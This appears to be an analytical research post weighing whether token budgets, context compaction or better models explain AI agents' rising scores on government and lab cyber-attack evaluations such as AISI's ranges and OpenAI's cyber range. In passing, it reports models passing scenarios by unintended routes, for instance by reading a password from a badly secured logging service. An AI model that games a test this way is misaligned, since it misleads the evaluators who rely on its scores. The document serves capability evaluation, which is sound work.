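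Rereading earlier context may explain part of that jump, since it makes the token total grow faster than the number of turns until compaction begins. The human times are also uncertain, because AISI timed experts on just over a third of its narrow tasks and used estimates for the rest. It has only a few timings for the six longest tasks.

For an individual task, the time a human would need is a poor guide to the token budget an agent will need. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) compared token use on a software benchmark with experts' estimates of how long each fix would take. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) was 0.32, and 6.7 percent of the tasks rated at under 15 minutes used more tokens than the average task rated at over an hour. The comparison included wasteful runs, which AISI's method excludes, so some of the scatter comes from the agents rather than the tasks. AISI's broader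 point that a fixed cap tends to cut off the longest tasks first can hold even if the correlation is weak.

The finding also raises a problem for the claim that larger budgets produced the gains. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that token use can rise because models spend more on the same tasks, or because they complete larger tasks. If a new model can carry out a 20-hour attack, the tester has to allow enough tokens for it, even though the improvement came from the model.

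Data from McFadyen and colleagues suggest that larger token budgets improved results on security tasks mainly by letting agents solve harder tasks, rather than by letting them use more tokens on the same ones. On 27 narrow tasks that every model in their comparison could solve, their fitted trend implies that models from April 2026 wrote about 60 percent fewer output tokens per solution than models from April 2025. That figure excludes text the models reread.

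### Other budget sweeps

A separate team found a similar rise on offensive security tasks. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran agents on Cybench, a public set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges, with three attempts at each. They capped the dollar cost of each attempt without telling the agents. DeepSeek v4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 86.4 percent with a cap of $2.10. When the researchers cut off the same runs at $0.80, its score fell to 76.1 percent, or about four fewer challenges. GPT-5.5 gained much less from the higher cap, because by $0.80 it had already solved most of the challenges it could.

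The same team found almost no gain on defensive work, in which agents investigated two attacks using security logs from a simulated company. Doubling the spending cap from $2.10 to $4.20 raised DeepSeek v4 Flash's score from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. But its tool calls rose by only 11 percent, which suggests that most runs had ended before reaching the lower cap. The agent made little use of the larger budget, so the result is weaker evidence of what it could have achieved by working for longer.

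Outside security, the four agent systems that Liu and colleagues tested kept improving as their budgets rose from 100,000 to 100 million tokens. The researchers measured the gains in Elo points, where a 400-point lead means ten-to-one odds of having the better solution. Taking the best of many independent attempts gains exactly 400 points for each tenfold increase in tokens, because the best of ten attempts has ten-to-one odds of beating one more. The agents' gains per tenfold increase rose to a peak and then declined. The equal gains per doubling that AISI found may also shrink at budgets larger than those it has tested, so the projection of 650 million tokens for a 50 percent success rate could be too low.

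### Where a larger budget added little

McFadyen and colleagues also raised the budgets on five benchmarks outside security, starting from the top of the range that published tests typically use. The table puts their average gains beside the two results from Kassianik and colleagues, and divides each gain by the number of doublings:

| Test | Increase in budget | Gain in points | Gain per doubling |
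|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench (DeepSeek v4 Flash) | $0.80 to $2.10 | 10.3 | 7.4 |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million to 10 million tokens | 11.7 | 3.5 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million to 10 million tokens | 1.3 | 2.8 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (academic questions) | 64,000 to 5 million tokens | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| Security log investigation (DeepSeek v4 Flash) | $2.10 to $4.20 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
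| SWE-Bench Pro (software) | 16 million to 30 million tokens | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 to 10 million tokens | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The starting points differ, so the last column is only a rough comparison. The low figure for SWE-Bench Pro is measured from a starting budget that was already large. AISI reports a gain of about 25 percent on the two software benchmarks together between 1 million and 10 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure averages six models on just 12 problems, and the models differed widely.

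HealthBench is the clearest case of extra budget adding almost nothing. Models answer medical questions without tools, and another model grades the answers against criteria written by doctors. All six models levelled off within 16,000 tokens, and a budget more than 600 times larger left the average score almost unchanged. AISI's explanation is that extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running a program or testing an exploit. McFadyen and colleagues add that the grading or the scaffold could also be responsible.

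This is only weak evidence against the budget explanation for intrusion tests, where agents can usually check their work. It even makes the security curves more informative. A curve of success by a given budget can never fall, but the HealthBench result shows that it can stay flat as the budget grows.

Feedback from the test itself may have helped the security agents, though. In the security data that McFadyen and colleagues used, agents learned whether they had completed the task, while a real attacker may not know whether a stolen file is the one that matters. The researchers tested models with and without feedback on Humanity's Last Exam, where resubmitting answers added 25 points when models were told whether each answer was right and 9 points when they weren't. The effect on TerminalBench, which is closer to hacking, was smaller and not statistically significant. No such comparison exists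 for the security tasks.

The hardest objection to answer is that the gains may have depended on the scaffold as well as the token budget. In their joint study, AISI and Irregular both gave their agents a way to compact their context, and they say they cannot precisely separate the effect of scaffold design from that of the model. They used the same type of scaffold for older and newer models, so the scaffold is unlikely to explain why the newer ones gained more. But compaction could still be necessary for any model to gain at high budgets, because without it an agent can't use the rest of its budget once its context window is full. The solutions that AISI found between 10 million and 50 million tokens, and the completions of The Last Ones above 30 million, may therefore have depended on compaction as much as on the tokens.

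## The case that context compaction produced the gains

The larger token budgets of 2025 and 2026 may have raised scores mainly because compaction let agents keep working after their context windows filled. OpenAI made a similar claim in November 2025, when it released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max.

### How compaction works

In the simplest form, which Vaughan (2026) describes in *Codex Model Lineage*, the scaffold manages the whole process. In an intrusion test, one cycle would look roughly like this:

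1. After each turn, the scaffold counts the tokens in the record.
2. When the count reaches a threshold (100,000 tokens in Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex), the scaffold pauses the attack and asks a model, usually the same one, for a summary. A useful summary would cover the goal, the machines reached so far, the passwords found, the attempts that failed and the next step.
3. The scaffold discards the old turns and builds a new prompt from the original instructions and the summary. It may also keep the last few turns word for word.
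4. The model reads the new prompt and issues its next command.

Compaction does not change the simulated network. The agent keeps its files and stolen accounts, and loses only some of the information about them in its context.

If the scaffold cuts a 100,000-token record to 10,000 tokens, most of what it removes is output the agent won't need again, such as lists of closed ports. But the summary is written before anyone knows what will matter later, so it may omit something useful, such as a password for a service the agent hasn't found yet. If the summary leaves out a failed exploit, the agent may try it again, and if it wrongly lists a machine as a dead end, the agent no longer has the evidence that would correct the mistake.

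These losses add up over a long run. If each compaction preserves a given fact with probability r, the fact survives m compactions with probability r^m. An agent that uses ten context windows goes through nine compactions, so a fact with r = 0.95 survives 63 percent of the time and one with r = 0.99 survives 91 percent of the time. The 900-turn run in the earlier example would go through 19 compactions, which lowers the survival rates to 38 and 83 percent. An agent can often recover a lost fact by running the command again, which takes a few turns. It can also save important details to a file, as long as the summary records that the file exists.

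A summary that drops old mistakes might also improve an agent's next steps. Sinha and colleagues found that some models became less accurate later on when the record contained planted errors.

### Training a model to use compaction

OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) describes the model as the company's first "natively trained" to work across several context windows, over millions of tokens in a single task. OpenAI doesn't explain the training. Presumably the model practised on tasks too long for one window and received a reward based on the final result. Such training would favour summaries that contain what the model needs in the next window, and would also teach it how far to trust a summary at the top of its prompt.

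A model that is only given a summarising tool has had no such training. Vaughan lists the likely problems: the software may summarise badly, the model may misinterpret the summary, and the work may become less coherent over long stretches. Vaughan puts GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in this group and says built-in compaction began with its successor, GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI's own description of the training contradicts this and is the more authoritative source.

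Even a model trained to use compaction needs a scaffold that supports it, so a tester who runs the model without one may get little benefit from the training. This makes compaction hard to classify, because it depends partly on the model's skill and partly on what the tester allows.

### OpenAI's claim about GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

OpenAI says the model's better handling of long tasks is "one of the primary causes" of its higher security scores. It argues that most security challenges require an agent to explore many paths, and that the commands can produce long logs that quickly fill the context window. To measure what the model could do, OpenAI let it use up to 10 context windows.

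OpenAI links two results more directly to compaction. It reports that on capture-the-flag challenges, compaction let the model keep making progress where it would otherwise have failed when its context window filled. It gives the same explanation for the model's gains on CVE-Bench, a public test in which agents find and exploit flaws in web applications.

OpenAI's Cyber Range also showed a clear gain. In the four scenarios with results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and three earlier models, GPT-5 passed none, GPT-5.1 passed one, GPT-5-Codex passed two, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed all four. The new model also passed two of four scenarios that OpenAI had just added. It earned a partial pass on a third, Leaked Token, because it had exploited an unintended misconfiguration, according to OpenAI's footnote.

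This evidence is limited because OpenAI published no results for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max with compaction switched off, and the older models it used for comparison differed in other ways too. Scores had also begun to rise before any OpenAI model was trained for compaction, when GPT-5-Codex passed two range scenarios that GPT-5 had failed. In its announcement of GPT-5.2-Codex, OpenAI describes three sharp jumps on one of its core security tests. The first came with GPT-5-Codex, so something other than compaction training must have caused it.

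### The outside tests of the same model

Three outside organisations tested GPT-5.1-Codex-Max before its release, and OpenAI reports their results in the same system card. Apollo Research, one of the three, tests models for deception and sabotage.

| Tester | Tasks | Use of compaction | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Four range scenarios | Up to 10 context windows | 4 passed, against 0 for GPT-5 |
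| Irregular | 41 narrow security tasks | Little | 26 solved, against 29 for GPT-5 |
| METR | Tasks used to estimate time horizons | Tried a compaction scaffold and its usual one | No significant difference |
| Apollo Research | Deception and sabotage tasks | Reran the longer tasks with compaction | Slightly better overall, worse in some settings |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5 each solved 17 of Irregular's 18 easy challenges. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved 9 of the 17 medium challenges and none of the six hard ones, while GPT-5 solved 11 medium and one hard. Irregular's scaffold supported compaction, but Irregular didn't have time to experiment with it much, and OpenAI notes that fuller use of compaction could have produced higher scores.

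Together, the OpenAI and Irregular results look like an experiment on compaction. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max did far better than GPT-5 when it had ten context windows, but no better when it used little compaction. One would expect this pattern if compaction had produced most of the gain.

But the two organisations differed in more than their use of compaction. Irregular used narrow tasks, many of which an agent may be able to solve within one context window. If so, compaction would have made little difference, and the result would mean that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was no more skilled than GPT-5 at tasks of that kind. OpenAI also knew how to get the best out of its own model, whereas Irregular was short of time to tune its set-up. The scoring differed as well, since OpenAI counts a scenario as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds. And a gap of three tasks in 41 could be chance, so Irregular's test could also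 have missed a modest improvement.

METR and Apollo came closer to a controlled comparison, because each ran the same model with and without compaction. METR found that the model did not do significantly better in a compaction scaffold than in METR's usual scaffold, though METR had two weeks for the evaluation and may not have made full use of OpenAI's compaction tools. It estimated that the model could complete tasks of 2 hours 42 minutes half the time, compared with 2 hours 15 minutes for GPT-5, but the uncertainty ranges, 75 to 350 minutes and 65 to 270 minutes, largely overlap.

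Apollo reran, with compaction, every task configuration in which at least one run had exceeded 100,000 tokens. Performance improved slightly overall but got worse in some settings. Summaries may have lost useful information in those settings, but OpenAI gives no figures, so the declines could also be noise.

These two results are evidence against a large, general benefit from compaction. They are weaker evidence about network intrusion, which neither METR's nor Apollo's comparison covered, and where long command output fills the window unusually fast. Compaction also can't help a run that never fills a window, and most of the runs Apollo repeated may have been short, since its rule needed only one long run per configuration. Together, the outside tests show that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's advantage depended on who tested it and how, but they don't show that compaction was the reason.

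### Scores on the later versions of the range

OpenAI's later cards provide another test of the explanation, because they compare several models that could use compaction. When OpenAI released GPT-5.2-Thinking in December 2025, it had nine scenarios. GPT-5.2-Thinking passed six and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed seven. A week or so later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) raised the number of scenarios to 11 and added GPT-5.2-Codex, a version of GPT-5.2 optimised for coding agents. The February 2026 update brought the total to 15.

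The table gives the number of scenarios that each model passed, with its score on all 15:

| Model | 11 scenarios from December 2025 | 4 added in February 2026 | Score on all 15 | Compaction in OpenAI's tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 9 | 0 | 60% | Yes, up to 10 windows at first release |
| GPT-5.2-Thinking | 7 | Not fully tested | 47% or more | Apparently not |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 8 | 0 | 53% | Very likely |
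| GPT-5.3-Codex | 10 | 2 | 80% | Very likely |
| GPT-5.4-Thinking | 10 | 1 | 73% | Not stated |
| GPT-5.5 | 11 | 3 | 93% | Not stated |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's score fell from 82 percent on the 11 scenarios to 60 percent on the 15 because it failed all four new ones; its earlier results did not change. The score for GPT-5.2-Thinking is a lower bound. OpenAI says in the card for GPT-5.4-Thinking that it never fully tested GPT-5.2-Thinking on the four new scenarios, and counted them as failures because partial testing suggested the model was unlikely to pass.

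OpenAI doesn't state for each range result whether the model used compaction, so the last column relies on indirect evidence. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2-Thinking scored 11 points below GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on CVE-Bench and adds that the latter can work across several context windows, which implies that GPT-5.2-Thinking could not, or at least did not. OpenAI attributes part of GPT-5.2-Codex's gains on capture-the-flag challenges to compaction. By February 2026, OpenAI was describing compaction as part of the set-up for its risk evaluations in general, so GPT-5.3-Codex almost certainly had it on the range.

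GPT-5.1-Codex-Max passed 9 of the 15 scenarios, the newer GPT-5.2-Codex passed 8, and GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12. If all three used compaction, then compaction alone can't explain the differences. GPT-5.3-Codex passed everything that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed and three more scenarios, including one that required reverse engineering and one with an unreliable connection to the target. It might have been better at writing and using summaries or better at the attack steps, but the scores don't show which.

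### The two versions of GPT-5.2

The comparison between GPT-5.2-Thinking and GPT-5.2-Codex is the closest thing to a test of compaction on the range. The two share a base model, and apparently only the Codex version worked across several windows. Both passed the same seven of the 11 scenarios of December 2025. GPT-5.2-Codex also passed Leaked Token, but by a route that OpenAI says was unintended. Compaction and extra training for coding agents therefore added no passes by the intended routes. Without Leaked Token, GPT-5.2-Codex would also have scored 47 percent on the 15 scenarios.

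On CVE-Bench, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max beat GPT-5.2-Thinking by 11 points, and GPT-5.2-Codex did slightly better than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. GPT-5.2-Codex therefore led GPT-5.2-Thinking by more than 11 points, or about four of the 34 challenges that OpenAI ran. OpenAI attributes the gains over earlier models to work across multiple context windows, though the coding training may have contributed.

Scoring could explain why a benefit appears on CVE-Bench and not on the range. CVE-Bench measures how often a single attempt succeeds, while a scenario on the range counts as passed if any of 16 trials succeeds. If compaction doubled the success rate on a scenario from 20 to 40 percent per trial, the chance of a pass would rise only from 97 percent to almost 100. Compaction could turn a fail into a pass only on scenarios where success was rare or impossible without it.

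GPT-5.2 may instead have failed the remaining scenarios because it couldn't do one of the steps, in which case extra context windows would not have helped.

Small differences between range scores deserve little weight. A model that succeeds in 5 percent of trials has a 56 percent chance of passing a scenario, so a repeat of the test could easily reverse the result. Models can also pass a scenario by an unintended route. OpenAI found that GPT-5.3-Codex had solved the HTTPS Oracle scenario by reading a password from a badly secured logging service. After OpenAI closed that route, the model solved the scenario as intended. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had passed HTTPS Oracle before the fix, and OpenAI doesn't report which route it took.

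OpenAI stopped emphasizing compaction as range scores rose. It attributes GPT-5.5's 93 percent score to the model's persistence at exploitation, and the security section of the model's system card doesn't mention compaction. Persistence would help little if an agent had to stop at the end of its first context window, but compaction doesn't make an agent persistent.

### Irregular's comparison of three models

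Irregular's tests of GPT-5.3-Codex are also hard to reconcile with a simple compaction explanation. OpenAI reports these average success rates on Irregular's narrow tasks:

| Domain | GPT-5.3-Codex | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.2-Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network attack simulation | 86% | 68% | 100% |
| Vulnerability research and exploitation | 72% | 75% | 80% |
| Evasion | 53% | 52% | 53% |

GPT-5.3-Codex ran with compaction. GPT-5.2-Thinking, an older model that OpenAI had apparently tested without compaction, did as well or better in every domain. But according to Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, both older models ran in Irregular's own agent and not in Codex, so the 14-point gap on network challenges could reflect the difference in scaffolds. Irregular judged the three models "materially similar".

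It is also unclear how much compaction the older models had. Irregular gave its agents context compaction in the joint study with AISI, but doesn't say whether it did so here. The safest reading is that a model didn't need OpenAI's trained compaction to solve these network challenges, which fits with the challenges being designed as narrow tasks.

Neither of the two Codex models completed any scenario in CyScenarioBench, Irregular's multi-stage suite, where they might have been expected to gain more. Irregular found that GPT-5.3-Codex often made a promising start, such as identifying a plausible way in, but then failed to reason coherently from one stage to the next or to adapt when an earlier assumption proved wrong. Compaction should make such failures less likely if the summaries are good, so either the summaries lost something important or the model planned badly with the information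 it had.

GPT-5.4-Thinking then solved 5 of the 11 scenarios. OpenAI reports the same turn limit and compaction threshold as in the tests of GPT-5.3-Codex, so those settings can't account for the rise from zero to five. OpenAI doesn't name the scaffold that Irregular used for GPT-5.4-Thinking, so a different one could have helped. GPT-5.2-Thinking had solved one scenario, more than either Codex model.

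### Where compaction does seem necessary

The best evidence for compaction comes from much longer runs. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests models, used GPT-5.3-Codex to look for unknown flaws in real software. According to OpenAI, CAISI saw the model keep making meaningful progress across many compaction windows, with new findings after 50 million or more unique tokens and tens of hours of analysis.

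"Unique" presumably means that CAISI counted each token once, however often the model reread it. If the scaffold had compacted the record from 100,000 tokens to 10,000 each time, 50 million unique tokens would have filled more than 500 windows. No single window discussed here could hold 50 million tokens, so the agent could not have kept going in one run without compaction or some substitute for it. The observation doesn't show how much the agent would have found with a worse method of compaction, or how much CAISI's own security experts guided the model.

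Agents on a range need far fewer context windows than that, and newer models may need even fewer. OpenAI reported in its announcement of GPT-5.3-Codex that the model reached its scores on two coding benchmarks with fewer tokens than any earlier model. If the same holds for intrusion tests, a newer model would fill its window later and depend less on compaction, even while scoring higher.

### Testing compaction on its own

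None of OpenAI's system cards from GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to GPT-5.5 gives range scores for the same model with compaction on and off. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI plots performance against reasoning effort, the amount of thinking a model does on a problem. A tester could plot performance against the number of context windows in the same way, allowing one window, then two, five and ten, while keeping the model and scaffold fixed.

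Testers could also check their existing logs for runs in which the agent reached its goal before the first compaction, because compaction did not help those runs. Suppose a model passed 12 scenarios, and in 10 of them at least one trial succeeded before the first compaction. Compaction could then explain at most two of the 12 passes. The true number might be lower, because a scaffold often compacts the record before the context window is full, and an agent without compaction could have used the remaining space to finish.

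Like AISI's capability curves, this method assumes that a tighter limit would not have changed the agent's behaviour. But a model trained with compaction may print long listings freely, even though an agent limited to a single context window would do better to save space. To check the assumption, a tester would have to rerun the scenarios with compaction off and tell the agent how much context it has.

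## The case that better models produced the gains

AISI's capability curves hold the model fixed and vary its budget. To measure what a better model adds, a tester has to change the model and keep the budget and scaffold the same. Newer models don't always score higher in these comparisons (GPT-5.2-Thinking trailed an older model on OpenAI's range), but on AISI's tests they have scored much higher. People who credit the models can argue that scores would have climbed steeply even without higher limits, and that larger budgets mostly revealed skill the models had gained in training.

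### The Last Ones at 100 million tokens

In its April 2026 evaluation, AISI let Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, with ten attempts each. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps. Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16 and never finished. AISI has since added results for GPT-5.5 and for a newer version of Mythos Preview:

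| Model | Attempts at up to 100 million tokens | Completed |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex | 20 (5 each) | 0 |
| Opus 4.6 | 10 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10 | 0 |
| Mythos Preview, first version | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 10 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 10 | 6 |

The six older models failed all 40 attempts, while GPT-5.5 and the two versions of Mythos Preview finished 12 of 30. If all 70 attempts had been equally likely to succeed, the chance of all 12 completions falling among those 30 would have been about 1 in 120,000. Every model in the table had the same token budget, so a larger budget can't explain the difference.

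Anthropic's and OpenAI's models divide text into tokens differently, so equal token counts don't give them exactly equal allowances. But the pattern also holds within each company. Anthropic's completions rose from none with Opus 4.6 to three with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's rose from none with GPT-5.4 to three with GPT-5.5.

A gap of six steps in the average reflects a large difference in reliability. Suppose the steps come in a fixed order and a model has the same chance q of getting past each one within its budget, counting all its tries. The average number of steps it completes is then

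q + q² + … + q³²

which equals 16 when q is about 0.953 and 22 when q is about 0.976. The chance of getting stuck for good at any given step would therefore have halved, from 4.7 to 2.4 percent. The formula also predicts that Opus 4.6 should finish 22 percent of its attempts and Mythos Preview 46 percent, and both did worse than that. Ten attempts each are too few to make much of the shortfall, but it is what one would expect if the later steps were harder than the early ones.

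### Two versions of Mythos Preview

AISI also compared two checkpoints of Mythos Preview, the newer of which it received after publishing its first evaluation. A checkpoint is a copy of a model saved at one stage of its training, so two checkpoints usually share a design but differ in the amount or kind of training. With the newer checkpoint, completions of The Last Ones rose from 3 in 10 to 6 in 10. It also completed Cooling Tower, the industrial range, in 3 of 10 attempts, while the earlier checkpoint had never completed it.

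Neither rise is conclusive by itself. If the two checkpoints were equally good at The Last Ones, the newer one would lead by at least three completions about 18 percent of the time. AISI's report on the first checkpoint doesn't include the number of attempts it made at Cooling Tower. If it made ten, and the two checkpoints were equally good at that test, all three successes would go to the newer one about 11 percent of the time. The two results are more persuasive together, since they come from separate networks and both favor the newer checkpoint.

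The first checkpoint got stuck in the office-computing sections of Cooling Tower, so the newer one may have succeeded mainly because it was better at that kind of work, which The Last Ones also requires. The result does not necessarily show a gain in industrial hacking.

### Long tasks under a small cap

Larger token budgets explain less well the gains on AISI's narrow-task tests, because AISI keeps the budget for those tests fixed at 2.5 million tokens. AISI uses the tests to estimate each model's time horizon, which here means how long a human expert would take to do tasks that the model completes 80 percent of the time.

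In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, compared with its November 2025 estimate of every eight months. Leaving any one model out of the calculation keeps the newer figure between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Higher token limits cannot explain any of this growth.

The next two models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, did much better than the trend. AISI puts the horizon of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. At one doubling every 4.7 months, the horizon would have grown to roughly 40 minutes by the following April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. But Mythos Preview solved all six tasks that AISI rates at eight hours or more, at least 30 times Sonnet 4.5's horizon, and did so on every attempt. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time.

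AISI can't say exactly how far the horizon has moved, because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 failed so rarely that the data no longer show where their reliability would start to fall. AISI's estimates of how long the tasks take human experts are also uncertain, but even if they were four times too high, the six tasks would take an expert two hours or more, still well beyond the trend.

The small cap probably understates the progress, too, since it holds recent models back more than their predecessors.

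### Zero Energy

By the autumn of 2026, models could finish both of AISI's earlier ranges, and AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing a harder one, Zero Energy, which simulates the office network of an invented company that does sensitive commercial research. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and, unlike the earlier ranges, no weak path deliberately left for models to find. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI built the range with the security firm SpecterOps and that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design.

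AISI tested three OpenAI models on it:

| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run of GPT-6.2 Astra took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50.

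Chance is very unlikely to explain GPT-5.6 Sol's failure. Even if AISI gave Sol only three attempts, and Sol were as good as GPT-6 Astra, the probability that all three failures in the 14 runs would be Sol's is 1 in 364. The models also couldn't have learned the answer from an earlier test, because AISI had never used the range before.

The two Astra models can't be ranked by completions, because both solved the range in every run. Twelve successes in twelve runs are compatible with any true success rate above about 74 percent, and eleven in eleven with any rate above about 72 percent. But GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 64 percent less time and cost 61 percent less than the other model's. A larger budget can let a model finish more often, but it can't make the typical successful run shorter and cheaper.

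Clock time depends on the speed of OpenAI's servers and cost depends on its prices, so either figure could mislead. But both fell by almost the same proportion, with GPT-6 Astra costing about $10 per hour of running and GPT-6.2 Astra about $11. The improvement could be an illusion only if the newer model ran nearly three times as fast on the servers and also cost far less per token.

#### How much the models were allowed to use

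The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is fair only if AISI gave all three models the same limits. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports times and costs for the test but no token limit. Constantin reports that AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so no run of that model can have lasted more than four days.

A run's cost gives a rough estimate of how many tokens it used. GPT-6 Astra's median run stayed within the 100 million tokens that AISI allowed on The Last Ones only if its tokens cost at least $4.29 per million on average. In the earlier example with compaction, only 2,000 of the 56,000 tokens in the average turn are new. If the rest cost a tenth as much as new input, the average token costs about 13 percent of the price of new input. New input would then have to cost about $32 per million tokens, or somewhat less because output costs more. At any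 lower price, the median run used more than 100 million tokens.

So AISI may well have allowed a larger budget on Zero Energy than on its earlier ranges. That would not affect the comparison between the two Astra models, where the better one used less. But the progress from The Last Ones in April to Zero Energy in November can't be treated as a same-budget comparison. AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder, but can't quantify the difference.

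#### The misconfiguration and the missing safeguards

Because of a set-up mistake, AISI gave the models more initial access to internal systems than it had intended. The models had no login credentials, but Thesis9 reports that they effectively began with a foothold in the network. The models therefore didn't show that they could break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version of the range.

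The extra access weakens the result as a measure of how well AI can attack a hardened company. If AISI made the same mistake in every run, GPT-5.6 Sol also had this access and still failed, so the comparison between models is little affected. The access also makes the starting point more like that of The Last Ones, where the agent has a foothold by design.

The models also ran without the cyber safeguards that OpenAI applies in public use, and AISI says the results don't reflect how they perform with those safeguards on. Turning them off is the right choice for comparing skill, because a model that refuses to attack would otherwise score the same as one that can't. According to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*, AISI switched the safeguards off for all three models. But if training had made GPT-5.6 Sol somewhat reluctant to attack, it could still have tried less hard than the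 other two. AISI could check for this by looking for refusals in its logs.

### Whether GPT-5.6 Sol needed more time or a different set-up

AISI accepts that GPT-5.6 Sol might have solved Zero Energy with more time, more tokens or different prompting. This possibility is worth taking seriously because AISI's joint study with Irregular concluded that testers need large token budgets to see what recent models can do, and because the same model has been underestimated before.

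GPT-5.6 Sol at first scored poorly on ARC-AGI-3, a set of two-dimensional puzzle games in which the player has to work out the rules. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the score tripled when the company let the model keep its earlier reasoning from turn to turn and enabled compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the public leaderboard had got past the first. If AISI's scaffold for Zero Energy lacked either feature, it could have held the model back in the same way.

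Irregular's results contain another hint that something besides difficulty was limiting GPT-5.6 Sol. Irregular compared it with GPT-6 Astra on FrontierCyber, the suite that uses real products as targets:

| FrontierCyber difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

A model that fails for lack of skill should do best on the easy challenges. GPT-5.6 Sol did no better on them than on the hard ones, so it may instead have stopped early or hit a problem in the set-up that had little to do with the target. But GPT-6 Astra did better on hard challenges than on medium ones, so Irregular's labels may be a poor guide to how hard the challenges are for models.

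However, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in every completed run on Zero Energy. If the set-up was poor, it was presumably poor for GPT-6 Astra too, so the newer model was at least better at working under bad conditions. That is a real advantage, but it is different from knowing how to attack a network.

AISI could answer part of the question without new tests by checking its logs, which should show whether GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts ended because they hit a limit or because the model stopped making progress. More time might have helped an agent that was still finding new accounts and machines when time ran out, but probably not one that had spent its last ten hours repeating the same scan.

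A proper test would need new runs of GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy, with the same starting access and the safeguards still off. The scaffold should let the model keep its reasoning and compact its context. The limit on each attempt should be far above what the successful models needed, such as four times GPT-6 Astra's median, which is about a week and $1,700. Twelve attempts would cost around $20,000 if GPT-5.6 Sol cost as much per hour to run as GPT-6 Astra. AISI would also need to run GPT-6 Astra in the new scaffold, because an improvement that helped both models equally would not explain the gap between them.

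If GPT-5.6 Sol finished most of these attempts, the lower limit or the old scaffold would have caused its original failure. A second batch with the old scaffold and the higher limit would show which. If it instead failed all twelve attempts in the first batch, its success rate under those generous conditions would be below 22 percent, at 95 percent confidence, and the case that GPT-6 Astra is more capable would be very strong.

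Prompting needs to be tested in a separate batch of runs, because a prompt can supply some of the skill that the test is meant to measure. Suppose AISI told GPT-5.6 Sol to treat the network as a research problem, write down hypotheses and build its own tools. The two Astra models worked that way without being told to. If GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded only with that instruction, it would have had the technical ability for each step but not the judgement to choose the approach. That would support the case for better models, even though GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the range.

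### What the newer models are better at

A "better model" could have more security knowledge, reason better in general, or get more done with each token. The comparisons above show that the newer models are better, but not always in which of these ways.

The efficiency gain is the easiest to see, since GPT-6.2 Astra reached the same result as GPT-6 Astra for 39 percent of the cost. Better skill at each step would produce some saving by itself. If p is the chance that a try at a step succeeds, an agent that keeps its progress needs 1/p tries per step on average. For skill alone to explain the whole saving, p would have to be about two and a half times as high for GPT-6.2 Astra as for GPT-6 Astra. Since p can't exceed 1, GPT-6 Astra's tries would have to succeed at most 39 percent of the time.

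That isn't absurd on a range with no planted route, since many tries would go into ideas that lead nowhere. But if GPT-6 Astra did better than that, GPT-6.2 Astra must also have used fewer tokens on each try, for example by writing less or running fewer commands. This fits McFadyen and colleagues' finding that newer models solve the same narrow tasks with less output.

Efficiency also complicates comparisons at a fixed token budget, because a model that uses half as many tokens per try gets twice as many tries from the same 100 million tokens. Some of Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 could therefore come from extra tries. That part of the lead would still be a gain from the model, since AISI gave both models the same budget.

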